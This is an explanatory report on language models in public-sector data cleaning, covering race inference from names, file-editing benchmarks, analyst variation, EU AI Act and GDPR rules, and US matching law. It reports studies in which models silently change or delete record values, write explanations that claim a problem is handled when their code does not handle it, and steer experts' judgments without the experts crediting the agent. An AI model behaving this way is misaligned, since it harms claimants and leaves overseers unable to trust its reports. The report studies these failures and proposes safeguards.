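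Haiku's decisions to withhold a gender label were often justified. In another 200-name trial, when prompted for the gender more commonly associated with each name, it answered every time and was right on 55%, little better than chance. But withholding labels also meant that it labelled only 10.4% of the mostly female names as female.

The third test used 300 authors cited in political science journals. Haiku agreed with a research assistant's coding of race for 89.5% of the authors it labelled, compared with 80.3% for a tool using census surnames alone. The researchers had chosen many hard cases, and after they adjusted for this, both agreed with the assistant about 94% of the time. The assistant had judged race from public profiles, so these scores measure agreement with one person's impression, not with how the authors describe themselves. The assistant could not decide for 63 authors,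 and a second person agreed with the assistant on 86.7% of the race codes they compared.

### How labels change a comparison

Agencies usually want race labels so they can compare groups. A tool can distort the comparison by putting people in the wrong group (misclassification) or by leaving out people who differ from the rest of their group (selection). The eight voters below are invented.

| Voter | Own answer | Age | Democrat? | Tool that labels everyone | Tool that can answer "Unknown" |
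|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | White | 60 | No | White | White |
| Davis | White | 56 | Yes | White | White |
| Brown | White | 52 | No | White | White |
| Clark | White | 48 | No | White | White |
| Johnson | Black | 62 | Yes | Black | Unknown |
| Miller | Black | 50 | Yes | White | Black |
| Jones | Black | 50 | No | Black | Black |
| Williams | Black | 38 | Yes | Black | Black |

By their own answers, 25% of the white voters and 75% of the Black voters are Democrats, a gap of 50 percentage points. The tool that labels everyone labels Miller, who is Black, as white. This changes the shares to 40% of white voters and 67% of Black voters, and the gap shrinks to 27 points. The other tool's labels are all correct, but it skips Johnson, the oldest Black voter. This lowers the average age of the Black voters from 50 to 46 and doubles the age gap between the two groups from four years to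 eight.

In the North Carolina sample, white voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters by their own reported race. Haiku's labels put the gap at 10.3 years, an error of 6.0. Because Pipal and colleagues knew each voter's own answer, they could calculate exactly how much each source contributed to the error, and 4.4 of the 6.0 years came from voters Haiku had left blank. The Black voters it marked "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters. The Black voters it refused outright to label were younger, which slightly reduced the error. These age differences may arise because younger people have more distinctive first names, but the study could not establish the cause.

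An analyst can't correct this by giving each labelled Black voter more weight, because the labelled voters are too young to represent the unlabelled ones. Filling Haiku's blanks with pyethnicity's labels removed nearly all the error in the age gap, but it made the estimate of party registration worse by adding pyethnicity's misclassifications.

For party registration, misclassification was the main problem. Among the sampled voters, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. Labels from every tool tested, including the conventional ones, understated this gap, by between 36% (Haiku) and 65% (Qwen). The conventional tool that used only census surnames labelled 82% of Black voters as white, so its "white" group contained thousands of Black Democrats.

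### Keeping the probabilities

Jeffrey's advice to report a probability instead of a verdict seems to suit this problem, but the result depends on how the analyst uses the probabilities. Suppose that everyone is either Black or white, and that 70% of Black voters and 20% of white voters are Democrats. Take two sets of voters of equal size. Judging by surname, each person in the first set is 80% likely to be Black, and each person in the second is 20% likely. Then 60% of the first set will be Democrats (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20), and 30% of the second.

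| Method | Calculation | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Label the first set Black and the second white | 60 − 30 | 30 points |
| Count each voter partly in both groups | (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30) − (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30) | 18 points |
| Ask how registration changes with the share of Black voters | 30 / (0.8 − 0.2) | 50 points |

Counting each voter partly in both groups makes the error larger, because every Black Democrat adds something to the white total. In the North Carolina data, this method understated the gap by 58% to 81%. The last method gets the right answer. The share of Black voters is 60 percentage points higher in the first set than in the second, and the share of Democrats is 30 points higher, so the share of Democrats would be 50 points higher in an all-Black group than in an all-white one.

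BIRDiE, a method from McCartan, Fisher and Goldin's *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), uses surnames on this principle but replaces the simple division with a statistical model. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. With BISG probabilities based on surname and county, it estimated the gap in party registration at 54.1 points, when the true gap was 52.9. When Pipal and colleagues let the results vary by county and used probabilities from surnames alone, BIRDiE understated the gap by as much as 12 points. Dasanaike found that when the model of the outcome ignored geography, BIRDiE overestimated the gaps in turnout and neighbourhood income, which depend heavily on where people live.

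BIRDiE needs probabilities, so it cannot use a one-word answer from Haiku. Pipal and colleagues used the language models' answers to update the BISG probabilities. This raised the share of voters classified correctly from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%, but was not shown to improve BIRDiE's estimates. One possible reason is that the update counts the surname twice, a weakness it shares with Ather's method for record pairs.

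### People without a category

A list of racial categories is a form of normalization, like a list of occupation codes. Of the 2,000 voters outside the four main groups, 60% had reported "other", 26% American Indian and 14% more than one race. The study's scheme had no category for any of them, so every label they received was wrong. Pyethnicity labelled them all, 46% as white, 24% as Black, 18% as Asian and 12% as Hispanic. Haiku left 65% of them blank, which is less wrong than mislabelling them but removes them from the results.

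A researcher can exclude these voters when measuring accuracy, but an agency with an empty race column doesn't know who they are, so it includes them in the groups it compares.

Small decisions about the list can also change the findings. Haiku could answer "Middle Eastern", but Pipal and colleagues treated that answer as missing. The US census has traditionally counted people of Middle Eastern origin as white. Doing the same would have changed about 1% of Haiku's answers and reduced its error in the age gap from 6.0 years to 5.4.

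Medicare's file includes a probability of being multiracial. When this is a person's highest probability, the file's single-category column lists the second most likely group, because the multiracial prediction is unreliable. Sorbero and colleagues advise against drawing any conclusions about American Indian or multiracial enrollees from imputed data. This is sensible, but an agency that follows the advice can't detect unfair treatment of those groups unless more people report their race. Tools that infer gender from names usually have only two categories. Pipal and colleagues cite an earlier survey of scholars in which every tool misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents.

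### Whether to infer race at all

In *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023), Greengard and Gelman defend imputation as a way to find racial disparities in lending, health care and elections when records of race are missing or unreliable. A law against collecting race makes it harder for officials to discriminate deliberately, but it also makes it harder to discover that a supposedly neutral procedure treats groups differently. Without the hospitals' records of ethnicity, the English hospital study could not have shown that Black children had more missed matches.

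However, some people leave questions about race or gender blank on purpose. Wang and colleagues note that job applicants may withhold their gender because they fear discrimination. Filling in the answer overrides that choice and may contradict how the person would have described themselves. Pipal and colleagues think that inferring identity from a name always needs a justification, and that the justification is weaker when the labels distort the comparison they were meant to inform.

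There is a good case for imputation when an agency compares large groups, uses a method it has tested on people whose race it knows, and keeps the results out of individual records. The case for assigning a race to a single claimant is poor. BISG usually understates disparities, according to McCartan and colleagues, so a gap it finds is probably real, but finding no gap is weak evidence that none exists. Haiku's labels don't err in a consistent direction, since they shrank one gap and more than doubled another.

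Agencies can also look for an answer the person has already given. Before imputing anything, Sorbero and colleagues used enrollees' answers from other years, which cut the missing share from 32.5% to 23.5%.

### Newer models

Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and its many blanks may not be typical of newer models. Dasanaike tested 35 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Luna, on 2,000 voters in each of four states. No model gave more than 27 answers outside the listed categories in any state. However, the prompt was different in that it offered "other" but not "unknown" and told the model to return only a category. When Dasanaike gave GPT-4o a minimal prompt with just the name and location, 1,842 of its 2,000 answers were unusable, so how often a model returns a usable category depends on the prompt as well as the model.

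Accuracy has improved less than one might expect. In North Carolina, Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 80.3% of voters correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 79.7%, while a version of BISG that also uses first and middle names reached 79.9%. GPT-6 Luna did worse than the much older GPT-4o in all four states. More reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. With its reasoning set to high, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of a racially balanced sample as white, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 33%.

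The best results for Black voters are much better than Haiku's. Gemini 3.0 Flash, which was also given the county, correctly identified 80% of Black voters in North Carolina, compared with 65% for the fuller version of BISG. But across Florida and North Carolina, the gaps in party registration between minority and white voters estimated from its labels were still off by 10.8 points on average, compared with 22.7 for ordinary BISG and 5.4 for BISG with BIRDiE. For turnout and neighbourhood income, estimates from Gemini's labels were more accurate than those from either BISG method. Dasanaike did not compare ages, so it is unknown whether the newer models' errors would distort an age gap as Haiku's blanks did.

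## Language models editing whole files

In the experiments on matching and race, a language model returned one short answer at a time, such as "yes" or "Hispanic", and could not change anything else in the file. An agency can also give a model the whole file and ask for a cleaned version. The model may then retype every name, date and amount, including those that were already correct. It could change Elizabeth Jones's £900 to £990 while fixing someone else's postcode, and the wrong figure would look as plausible as the right one.

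### Splitting a file and putting it back together

To grade such work, someone would normally have to prepare a correct version of every edited file. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoid this by using edits that can be undone. The three Microsoft researchers built a test called DELEGATE-52 from real documents in 52 fields, including accounting, genealogy and music notation. In one task, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into files by type of expense. In a new session, it has to merge those files into one ledger in date order, which should match the original if the model made no mistakes.

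Here is how a round trip might go wrong with an invented list of benefit payments.

| Date | Original file | After splitting by type and merging |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Jones, housing, £400 | Jones, housing, £400 |
| 10 May | Price, childcare, £120 | Price, childcare, £210 |
| 17 May | Reid, housing, £380 | (missing) |
| 24 May | Jones, childcare, £120 | Jones, childcare, £120 |

A program compares the two versions and gives a score out of 100. The score is based on content instead of spelling, so replacing 200 g of butter in a recipe with 0.2 kg is accepted, but replacing it with 800 g is penalized. Ten consecutive round trips make 20 edits, and errors from early edits carry over into later ones.

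| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost an average of about 25% in similarity after 20 edits, and all 19 models lost an average of 50%. A 25% loss in similarity doesn't mean that a quarter of the entries were wrong. The first column, where the best models lost between 3% and 6%, is more relevant to an agency that cleans a file once.

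Most round trips did little or no damage, and about 80% of the total loss came from a few that each lost 10 points or more. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had such a failure in 6.5% of runs by the second edit. If a supervisor checks ten files that the model has edited twice, and each has a 6.5% chance of serious damage, there is a 51% chance that all ten look fine. The supervisor might then stop checking.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, which an agency can often detect by counting rows, while the best models mostly left the entries in place but altered them, as with Price's £210. Asking another model whether the edited file matches the original is not a reliable check. When GPT-5.4 rated documents of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the program's scores. Models used as judges tended to be too generous, because a damaged document can still look much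 like the original.

### Which files and edits were hardest

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Python code was the only field in which most models reached that score, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in 11 of the 52 fields. Among files that resemble administrative records, models did better on database schemas, which define a database's tables and columns, and worse on earnings statements. They generally did well on repetitive, highly structured documents and badly on those with many words that occur only once. A claimant file has features of both, since its columns are regular but its names and addresses vary.

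In an analysis of GPT-5.2, the model also did much worse at splitting and merging documents and sorting content into categories than at making local changes to text. These harder edits are the ones that most often involve value judgments in record cleaning. Deduplication requires merging records, and coding "dinner lady" as an occupation requires classification, while removing a space from a postcode is only a local change.

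GPT-5.4's final score fell from 91.4 for documents of about 1,000 tokens to 59.9 for documents of about 10,000 tokens, which is only about 7,500 English words. A benefits office would have to divide a large file into pieces, but a model given one piece at a time cannot match an Elizabeth in the first piece with a Betty in the ninth. The office would still need a program such as Splink to bring possible duplicates together.

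DELEGATE-52 also leaves out some of the most important cleaning steps because nobody can reverse them from the finished file alone. Once a model has merged two people's records and discarded the originals, it cannot be instructed to recover who had which postcode. Laban and colleagues made some edits reversible by telling the model to save information that would otherwise be lost, such as the original order of a document's sections, in a separate file. Apart from those edits, the test measures whether a model preserves what it should leave alone, not whether it merges the right people.

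These scores are for models available by March 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. The final score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which are sixteen months apart. The best current models would probably lose considerably less than 25%. But an agency can run the round-trip test on a sample of its own files, and would learn more from that than from any published average.

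### Retyping a file or writing a program

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did worse than they had without the tools. GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT-4.1's from 49.5 to 40.4. With the tools, the models had to process two to five times as much text. They could have used code to search a file and change only the relevant cells, but they often still rewrote the files by hand. GPT-5.4 used code for 45% of its edits and GPT-4.1 for 10%. The tools were basic, and a better set might have helped.

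*AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* reports the opposite result for statistical programming. Six models attempted 40 tasks, and success rose from 84% to 97% when they could run their code and revise it. The two findings are compatible because a faulty program often stops with an error message that the model can act on, but no such message appears when a model types £210 instead of £120.

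An agency should therefore ask the model to write a program that cleans the file whenever a fixed rule is enough. A script that removes spaces from the postcode column does not change the earnings column, and a reviewer can check its few lines more easily than 10,000 edited rows. DELEGATE-52 excluded tasks that a short program could complete, so its scores are weak evidence about this kind of cleaning. The script can still apply a bad rule throughout the file, such as turning every blank into a zero.

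### Opposite conclusions from the same data

The change from £120 to £210 is wrong, and anyone with the original file can prove it. Other decisions have no correct answer to check against. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a training scheme raises earnings. Four people took part and four did not, and the file records everyone's monthly pay except one participant's. The other three earned £900, £1,000 and £1,100.

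| Treatment of the blank | Average with training | Average without training | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the person out | £1,000 | £950 | £50 gain |
| Enter zero | £750 | £950 | £200 loss |

The first choice makes sense if an employer failed to send a payslip, and the second if the participant has no job. An analyst who doesn't know which happened could defend either choice, so whether the scheme succeeds or fails depends on a single cell.

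*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) measured how much such choices can change a result. The researchers gave language models a dataset, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and let the models decide the rest, including how to clean the data and handle missing values. They collected 4,946 runs from four models on three datasets. The questions were whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news have political views that fit their ideology more closely. One of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also checked every run, including its own, for invented results and invalid methods, and passed 3,303 of them (67%).

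The runs that passed still gave different results. On the television question, some showed a positive effect and others a negative one. Bertran and colleagues traced the differences to choices in preparing and modelling the data, such as how many variables to adjust for, which type of regression to use and whether to combine surveys from different years. Human analysts disagree in the same way. Of the 29 teams that had earlier analysed the referee data, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

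The wording of the analyst's role also changed the results. The instructions ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to encouraging the model to try different analyses until one supported the hypothesis, a practice known as p-hacking. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these two roles by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. The checker rejected 57% of runs with the p-hacking role and 23% of those with neutral instructions, but the role still affected the conclusions of runs that passed.

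The large shifts behind the range of 34 to 66 points came from telling the model to look for support for the hypothesis. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference, so the range does not show that a careless adjective can reverse a finding. An agency should therefore worry less about the tone of its instructions than about whether they ask for a particular result, as "find the overpayments" does. Telangana's officials had to show savings from their matching system, and an official in that position could easily write such an instruction for a language model.

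The four models date from 2025. A language model checked whether each analysis was valid, so some of the "defensible" runs may contain mistakes that it missed. A stricter check would reduce the disagreement but not eliminate it, since the human teams also disagreed.

Errors and defensible disagreements need different remedies. An agency can find many of the errors in DELEGATE-52 by comparing each edited file with the original, and it should correct all of them. The comparison can show that a model replaced a blank with zero, but not whether it should have. To decide that, the agency needs a rule that somebody has chosen and can defend. Repeated runs can show where the choice changes the result. Bertran and colleagues suggest publishing the whole range of results with the instructions. A benefits office could clean the same file 20 times and send a caseworker every claim whose outcome changes.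 But an official who wants a certain answer could run the analysis 20 times and keep the run that gives it.

### When the explanation and the code differ

A reviewer may read a model's explanation instead of its code, especially if the code is long. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) show why this is risky. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write programs that use child welfare, health care and employment data to predict risk.

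The synthetic child welfare data described calls to a hotline. Staff investigated some calls and offered those families counselling and other help. If the help worked, these children were less likely to be the subject of another call, so a program trained on all the records would rate similar children as safer than they are. To estimate what would happen without help, the program should learn only from the cases that staff did not investigate, or apply an equivalent correction.

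Without a hint, the five newest models did this in 23% of their child welfare answers and 2% of their health care answers. In 57% of the child welfare answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not solve it. Some of those explanations disclosed that the program predicted outcomes under past practice, so the mismatch was not necessarily deceptive. But a busy manager could read a paragraph about the effect of past decisions and assume that the program had dealt with it.

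Clear instructions helped a great deal. When the prompt specified what to estimate, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100% of the programs were suitable. For the newest models, a plain description of how the agency would use the predictions worked nearly as well. Zhang and Coston studied prediction, not cleaning, but a model cleaning records could likewise write that blank earnings may be due to missing payslips and then enter zeros.

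### Experts who followed a coin flip

Organizations that use AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps, often rely on a person to approve the result. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the work while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested it in a randomized trial.

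Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, recruited 50 people who analyse cause and effect professionally. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative and had to recommend whether to expand or end an advice programme. This involved four choices with two reasonable options each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

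- measure success as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost;
- adjust for differences between farms or compare how each group changed over time;
- assess the effect on all member farms or only on those that had enrolled;
- count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

For each choice, the equivalent of a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The participants did not know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly, leave the data intact and change its position if the evidence clearly went against it.

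The participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the measure of success alone, the figure was 92%, according to Zhang and Coston. Participants who had already taken a side before the agent disagreed with them switched 60% of the time, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. Neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed how much influence the agent had.

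The coin flip had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the four earlier flips were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%, but the result is what one would expect if the earlier choices largely determine the estimate. Similarly, an official deciding whether to stop a payment has less freedom than it seems if a model has already chosen between £900 and £1,150.

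Afterwards, the participants remembered most of their choices correctly, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They may have found the arguments convincing, which would not be a failure of judgment, since both options were reasonable. But their written reasons gave a reader little sign of where the choice came from.

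The result depends partly on the unusual setup. The researchers told the agent to favour one side, whereas an ordinary agent might present both. The study used only one task and artificial data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. The agent spoke first on 77% of the choices, and many participants probably had no opinion when it spoke. An experienced benefits official might resist the agent more on a familiar question, such as whether to believe the tax office or the claimant.

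Even without instructions to favour a side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The analyses that Bertran and colleagues collected were far less uniform, probably because the team used four models and deliberately varied the instructions. Agencies that use the same model could make the same value judgment without discussing it.

### What a signature proves

A human reviewer can still be useful. In the same trial, 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent. An agency that banned such agents to protect its staff's independence might therefore get more independent decisions but also many more errors.

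*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals who all used the same agent for a data science assessment. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often slowed down to inspect the agent's work. These findings are compatible with the lower error rate in Anthropic's trial, because the participants chose how much to delegate, and those who delegated most may have been the least able to do the task themselves.

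The studies suggest that a reviewer's signature is better evidence that they looked for mistakes than that they made an independent choice. A reviewer who checks the cleaned file only for errors has no reason to reject a defensible rule, even if the agency would have chosen a different one. KIberblick makes the same point about reviews that search only for faults. HMRC defended its Child Benefit checks by saying that staff, not a computer, made the decisions. That defence would be even weaker if the staff had worked from a file cleaned by a language model.

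A second reviewer is a weaker check if both reviewers use the same agent. If two officials each independently follow the agent's preference 86% of the time, they will agree on 76% of choices (0.86² + 0.14²), even if neither has a view of their own. A manager could take this agreement as confirmation that the choices are right.

An agency could make the important choices before the model opens the file. It could write down its match threshold, which sources take precedence and how to treat blanks, then instruct the model to follow these rules. When a new choice comes up, the official could record a view before asking for the best argument on each side. Herdağdelen and colleagues similarly propose that agents ask for the expert's opinion first or argue for every option. Turner wants to be able to explain, before signing an analysis, how its conclusions would change under the alternatives. That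 is a good standard for a file used to decide payments, but few offices could apply it to every row, so they would have to apply it only to the rules. To check whether the model followed those rules, they would need a record of its edits.

### Confirmed errors in people's records

All these findings come from experiments, and few public cases confirm that a language model put a false fact in someone's official record. In the best-known case, Fortune reported in July 2025 that an NHS patient in London had received an invitation to diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. An AI tool had written a summary for his medical record that falsely listed the disease. Unlike the software that matched Syed Ali to a car, this tool generated text, but it was summarizing a document, not cleaning a database.

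There seems to be no confirmed case of a person losing a benefit because a language model cleaned a file badly. This offers little reassurance, because agencies have only recently begun to use these models and an unflagged edit leaves the person affected with no evidence of the change. The London patient found out because the false entry triggered a letter about a disease he knew he didn't have. Someone whose recorded earnings rose from £900 to £990 might notice only a slightly smaller payment.

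The NHS attributed the mistake to human error. A staff member had spotted the false information in the summary and corrected it, but accidentally saved the original version.

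## What the law requires of data cleaning

Legal protection usually starts with a decision about a person. Someone who is refused a benefit, for example, is normally given reasons and a right of appeal. An edit to a person's record may come with neither if it legally counts as clerical work done before the decision.

Suppose Eva and Ema Novak, twins who share a flat in an EU country, lose their jobs when a factory closes and apply for unemployment benefit in the same week. The benefits office uses a language model to remove duplicate applications. The model treats "Ema" as a misspelling of "Eva" and merges the two forms. Eva gets her benefit, but the office neither assesses nor refuses Ema's application.

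### What the EU AI Act exempts

Annex III of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists uses of AI that are "high-risk". Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. These systems are legal but must meet requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act applies only to software that infers how to produce its output, so it probably wouldn't cover a fixed formula like Robodebt's.

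Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system needs to meet only one of the article's four conditions. Two could apply to data cleaning: the system performs a narrow procedural task, or it performs a preparatory task before an assessment.

The Act's preamble seems to favour data cleaners. In the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, recital 53 lists a system "used to detect duplicates among a large number of applications" as an example of a narrow procedural task. Another example is turning unstructured data into structured data, which can include normalization. The preamble's examples of preparatory tasks include linking data.

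The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives a narrower interpretation. A narrow procedural task can include changing the format of data but not making a "value judgement of data relevant for decision-making", such as scoring data or labelling it more or less useful. Software that sorts visa files may mark exact duplicates among the attachments, provided it doesn't filter out or hide any documents.

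Some of the exemptions in the draft are still generous. A tool that summarizes medical reports for a caseworker deciding on healthcare benefits is exempt if the caseworker must review the relevant information. The tool that wrongly recorded diabetes for the London patient also wrote summaries, and a member of staff reviewed the one containing the error.

### Was the merge a procedural task?

The office could argue that merging the Novaks' forms is exempt. The recital mentions duplicates among applications, not just attachments. The model compares names and dates without considering who qualifies for benefit, and it finishes before any assessment starts. If one person really has applied twice, removing the surplus form makes no difference to what she receives. The European Commission also states in its draft that a system meeting one of the four conditions needs no separate risk test.

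Ema could reply that detecting a duplicate is different from removing it. The Commission wants the conditions for exemption interpreted narrowly, in light of the rule that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome. An application that nobody reads cannot succeed, so the merge settled the outcome for Ema. The two forms were also not exact duplicates, so the model had to judge whether a one-letter difference was a mistake and how much evidence was enough to treat two applicants as one.

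Under the draft, a tool that only flags applications with possible irregularities for a caseworker to investigate is also high-risk, because a flag can delay or stop a payment. It would be odd to regulate such a flag more strictly than a merge that prevents a caseworker from reviewing the application at all.

Ema has the better argument if the model merges forms without a person checking. A tool that marks identical forms and leaves both in the queue should be exempt. A tool that marks similar forms for a caseworker is a harder case, because a busy caseworker may close whatever it marks without checking.

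A provider could also argue that a deduplication tool doesn't evaluate eligibility or grant anything, so it isn't on the Annex III list. The Commission accepts this argument for software that only works out which office should handle an application. A tool that isn't on the list needs no exemption, so its provider has nothing to document or register. To prevent evasion, the Commission assesses connected AI systems as a whole. If the Novaks' forms went from the deduplication tool to a second model that assessed claims, the combination would be high-risk. But this rule doesn't apply if human caseworkers assess the claims, because there is no second AI system.

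### Profiling, paperwork and dates

A system on the list that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, economic situation or movements. Deciding whether two forms come from the same woman is probably not profiling, because it identifies her without evaluating anything about her. Filling in her missing June earnings is much closer to profiling, because the model predicts part of her economic situation. A provider that adds imputation to a deduplication tool might therefore lose the exemption for the whole product.

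The provider, usually the company that developed the system, decides whether the exemption applies. Before selling the system or putting it into service, the provider must write an assessment that covers:

- the system's intended purpose;
- why it would otherwise be high-risk;
- which of the four conditions it meets, and why;
- why it does not profile anyone.

The provider must also register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the assessment, overrule it and penalize a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

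Under the general part of the European Commission's draft, an agency too becomes a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. An agency that sets up an ordinary chatbot to sort benefit claims could therefore take on a developer's legal duties.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept the registration requirement but removed two entries from the form. One was the provider's summary of why the system was not high-risk. The database will still show which condition a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies.

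The regulation also postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities are already using by then have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly. The Commission planned to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can give an authoritative interpretation.

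Another amendment allows agencies to process data on ethnicity to check whether their matching software fails some ethnic groups more often than others, and to correct any such bias. It does not require them to check. An agency may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must delete the ethnicity data once it has corrected the bias.

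### Accuracy and the right to correction

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the Novaks' office whether or not its model is high-risk. It requires the office to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to be able to demonstrate that it complies. A false match makes the data inaccurate. After a silent edit, the office cannot show why it believed the new value, which makes compliance hard to demonstrate.

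Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed. The office normally has one month to respond to a request and can take two more if the request is complex. While the office checks whether the data are accurate, the person can ask it to restrict their use. After making a correction, the office must inform everyone it has disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For example, if it has sent the Novaks' merged record to a housing office, it should tell the housing office that the Novaks are two sisters.

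The right to correction helps people fix mistakes but is less useful against value judgments. Elizabeth Jones could demand that an office remove a stranger's wages from her record. But if the office codes her job as catering assistant instead of dinner lady, it has recorded nothing false. Storing two people's records as one person's is inaccurate, but a stored match probability of 78% is not inaccurate just because the records turn out to belong to different people, since about 22% of such pairs do.

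People also have to know that something is wrong before they can ask for a correction. They can request a copy of their data, but if the office overwrote the old value, the copy will contain only the new one.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave the woman her score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, withheld the factors behind the score and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

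The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If the score had counted only as a preparatory act, the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision it had not made, and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

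Such scoring is therefore illegal unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the person's right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to challenge the decision.

A match probability could qualify by the same reasoning. Suppose a central team links claimants to a vehicle register and sends caseworkers only the scores, and the caseworkers refuse nearly everyone with a high score. Like the lenders, the caseworkers could not explain the score. The comparison is weaker if the same office calculates the score and makes the decision, because the claimant can then ask it about both.

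Article 22 may cover match scores, although an agency could also object that a match score only estimates whether two records belong together, while a credit score evaluates a person. The CJEU relied on the fact that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, but Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that it covers other kinds too. A match that connects a claimant to a car also leads directly to a conclusion about their wealth.

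According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. A claimant would need similar evidence of how caseworkers use match scores. A high rate of agreement with the program doesn't prove that reviewers defer to it, since careful reviewers will also agree with an accurate program. A well-estimated match probability indicates how often careful reviewers should disagree. Among the 220 pairs that look like the Joneses, about 49 belong to different people, so reviewers who confirm all 220 are probably just accepting the score. Reviewers who confirm 99 out of 100 pairs with a 99% match probability may have checked every one.

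The ruling may help Ema even more, although applying it to her case would extend it beyond credit scoring. No person looked at the merge, and she lost an income because of it. The court defines "decision" broadly enough to include acts that significantly affect someone without formally deciding anything. The same merge could therefore be an exempt task under the AI Act and a restricted decision under the GDPR, since the AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules on such decisions in place.

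### The American matching statute

The US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 regulates the comparison of records, whether by a language model or a list of rules. It applies mainly when a federal agency compares its records with those of another agency or a state to check eligibility for federal benefits or recover money. The agencies must first sign a written agreement covering their legal authority, the purpose, the expected savings, the records involved and how they will verify the results. A board of senior officials in each federal agency must approve the agreement, which lasts for up to 18 months and can be extended for a year.

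Before an agency stops, reduces or finally refuses a payment because of a match, it must generally do three things:

1. verify the information independently;
2. notify the person of its findings and explain how to contest them;
3. wait for the response period to end, which is 30 days unless the benefit programme has its own deadline.

Verification includes confirming the amount of income or property, whether the person actually had access to it, and when. Robodebt's averages would have failed this check because they did not show when people earned their income, as would Syed Hyder Ali's car, because he did not have access to it. These rules would also prevent an agency from suspending payments before asking questions, as HMRC did with Child Benefit.

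An agency's board can waive independent verification if the data show only who received a federal benefit and how much, and the board is highly confident that the data are accurate. An agency can also act before the response period ends if waiting could threaten public health or safety.

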